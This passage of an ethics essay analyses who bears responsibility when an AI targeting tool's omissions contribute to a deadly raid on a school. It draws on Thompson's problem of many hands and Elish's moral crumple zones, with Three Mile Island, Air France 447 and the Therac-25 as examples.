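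In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne rejects Königs's claim that responsibility gaps can exist without being a problem. Champagne thinks a gap that bothers no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. That may be right about the word "gap", but it doesn't show that the raid left a responsibility gap.

A sensible remedy in a case like this is to decide beforehand who will answer for the tool's errors. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. A general who publicly promised to answer for the model's mistakes could take on a duty to explain, apologize and arrange compensation. The promise could not make a careful decision blameworthy, but it would give the family somebody to question.

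### Many hands

In a second version of the raid, the tests found 60 omissions in the 3,000 files, a rate of 2 percent, instead of none. The tester recorded this on page 40 of a report, but the official who approved the tool read only the first page, which listed the tool as having passed. The trainer assumed that officers had seen the full report. An analyst had caught two omissions at work and corrected them without telling anyone. The officer had heard only that the tool was reliable.

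Several people could have done more to prevent a death, but no single lapse seems serious enough to blame any of them for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. This problem can arise without AI. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody did anything wrong.

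Thompson would judge each official personally, by whether their conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily. Thompson rejects the usual response of blaming whoever is at the top, who may never have heard of the test. Thompson also rejects blaming the organization as a whole, because the tester and the trainer would then avoid questions about what they did. On Thompson's approach, the official who approved the tool probably deserves the most blame, because reading the results was part of the job. The analyst deserves less blame, and the officer deserves none.

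Several people can each be fully to blame for the same failure, though people sometimes assume that each person's share shrinks as more people are involved. If five guards fall asleep and any one of them could have raised the alarm, each has failed completely. Similarly, the tester, the official, the trainer and the analyst could each have made sure that the officer heard about the omissions.

Naming a general to answer for the tool would not be enough, because another warning could get lost in the same way. The force should make one person responsible for collecting known faults and telling every user about them, and should record who received each warning. Minab looks much more like a problem of many hands than a responsibility gap, since many people over several years could have helped keep the school off the target list.

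### The moral crumple zone

In a further variation of the case, the approval form has a box labelled "I have verified the intelligence", and the software will not send the order until the officer ticks it. After the raid, a spokesperson releases the form and blames human error. The officer acted as before and still had no way of knowing about the landlord's message, but is now the only person whose name the public knows.

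*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly put responsibility on someone who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, partly because no instrument in the control room directly showed a crucial water level. Managers had also left a recurring blockage unrepaired. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error.

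In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people aboard died. Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and was beginning to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. Many news reports still focused on the pilots.

Elish also cites how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. An armed force that considers a targeting tool safe because a person approves its output makes the same mistake. The official record will show anything the tool omits as a failure by the person who approved the output.

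Three Mile Island and Flight 447 are selected examples, and the operators in both made serious mistakes, as Elish acknowledges. People do not always blame the nearest operator. In the mid-1980s a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. After Minab, too, much of the early suspicion fell on AI.

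The remedy for misplaced blame is to hold people responsible for what they can control, and only that. Investigators should examine the testing, approval and training of the tool before anybody publicly blames the officer. The force could also change the label on the box the officer ticks to "I have read the reports cited", which the officer could truthfully confirm. A general's promise to answer for the tool would not clear the officer's name, and a register of faults would not help if investigators looked no further than the ticked box.

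A better change would be to show the officer a list of the reports the summary left out, with a line on each. An officer who saw the landlord's message on that list and ticked the box without opening it would deserve much of the blame.
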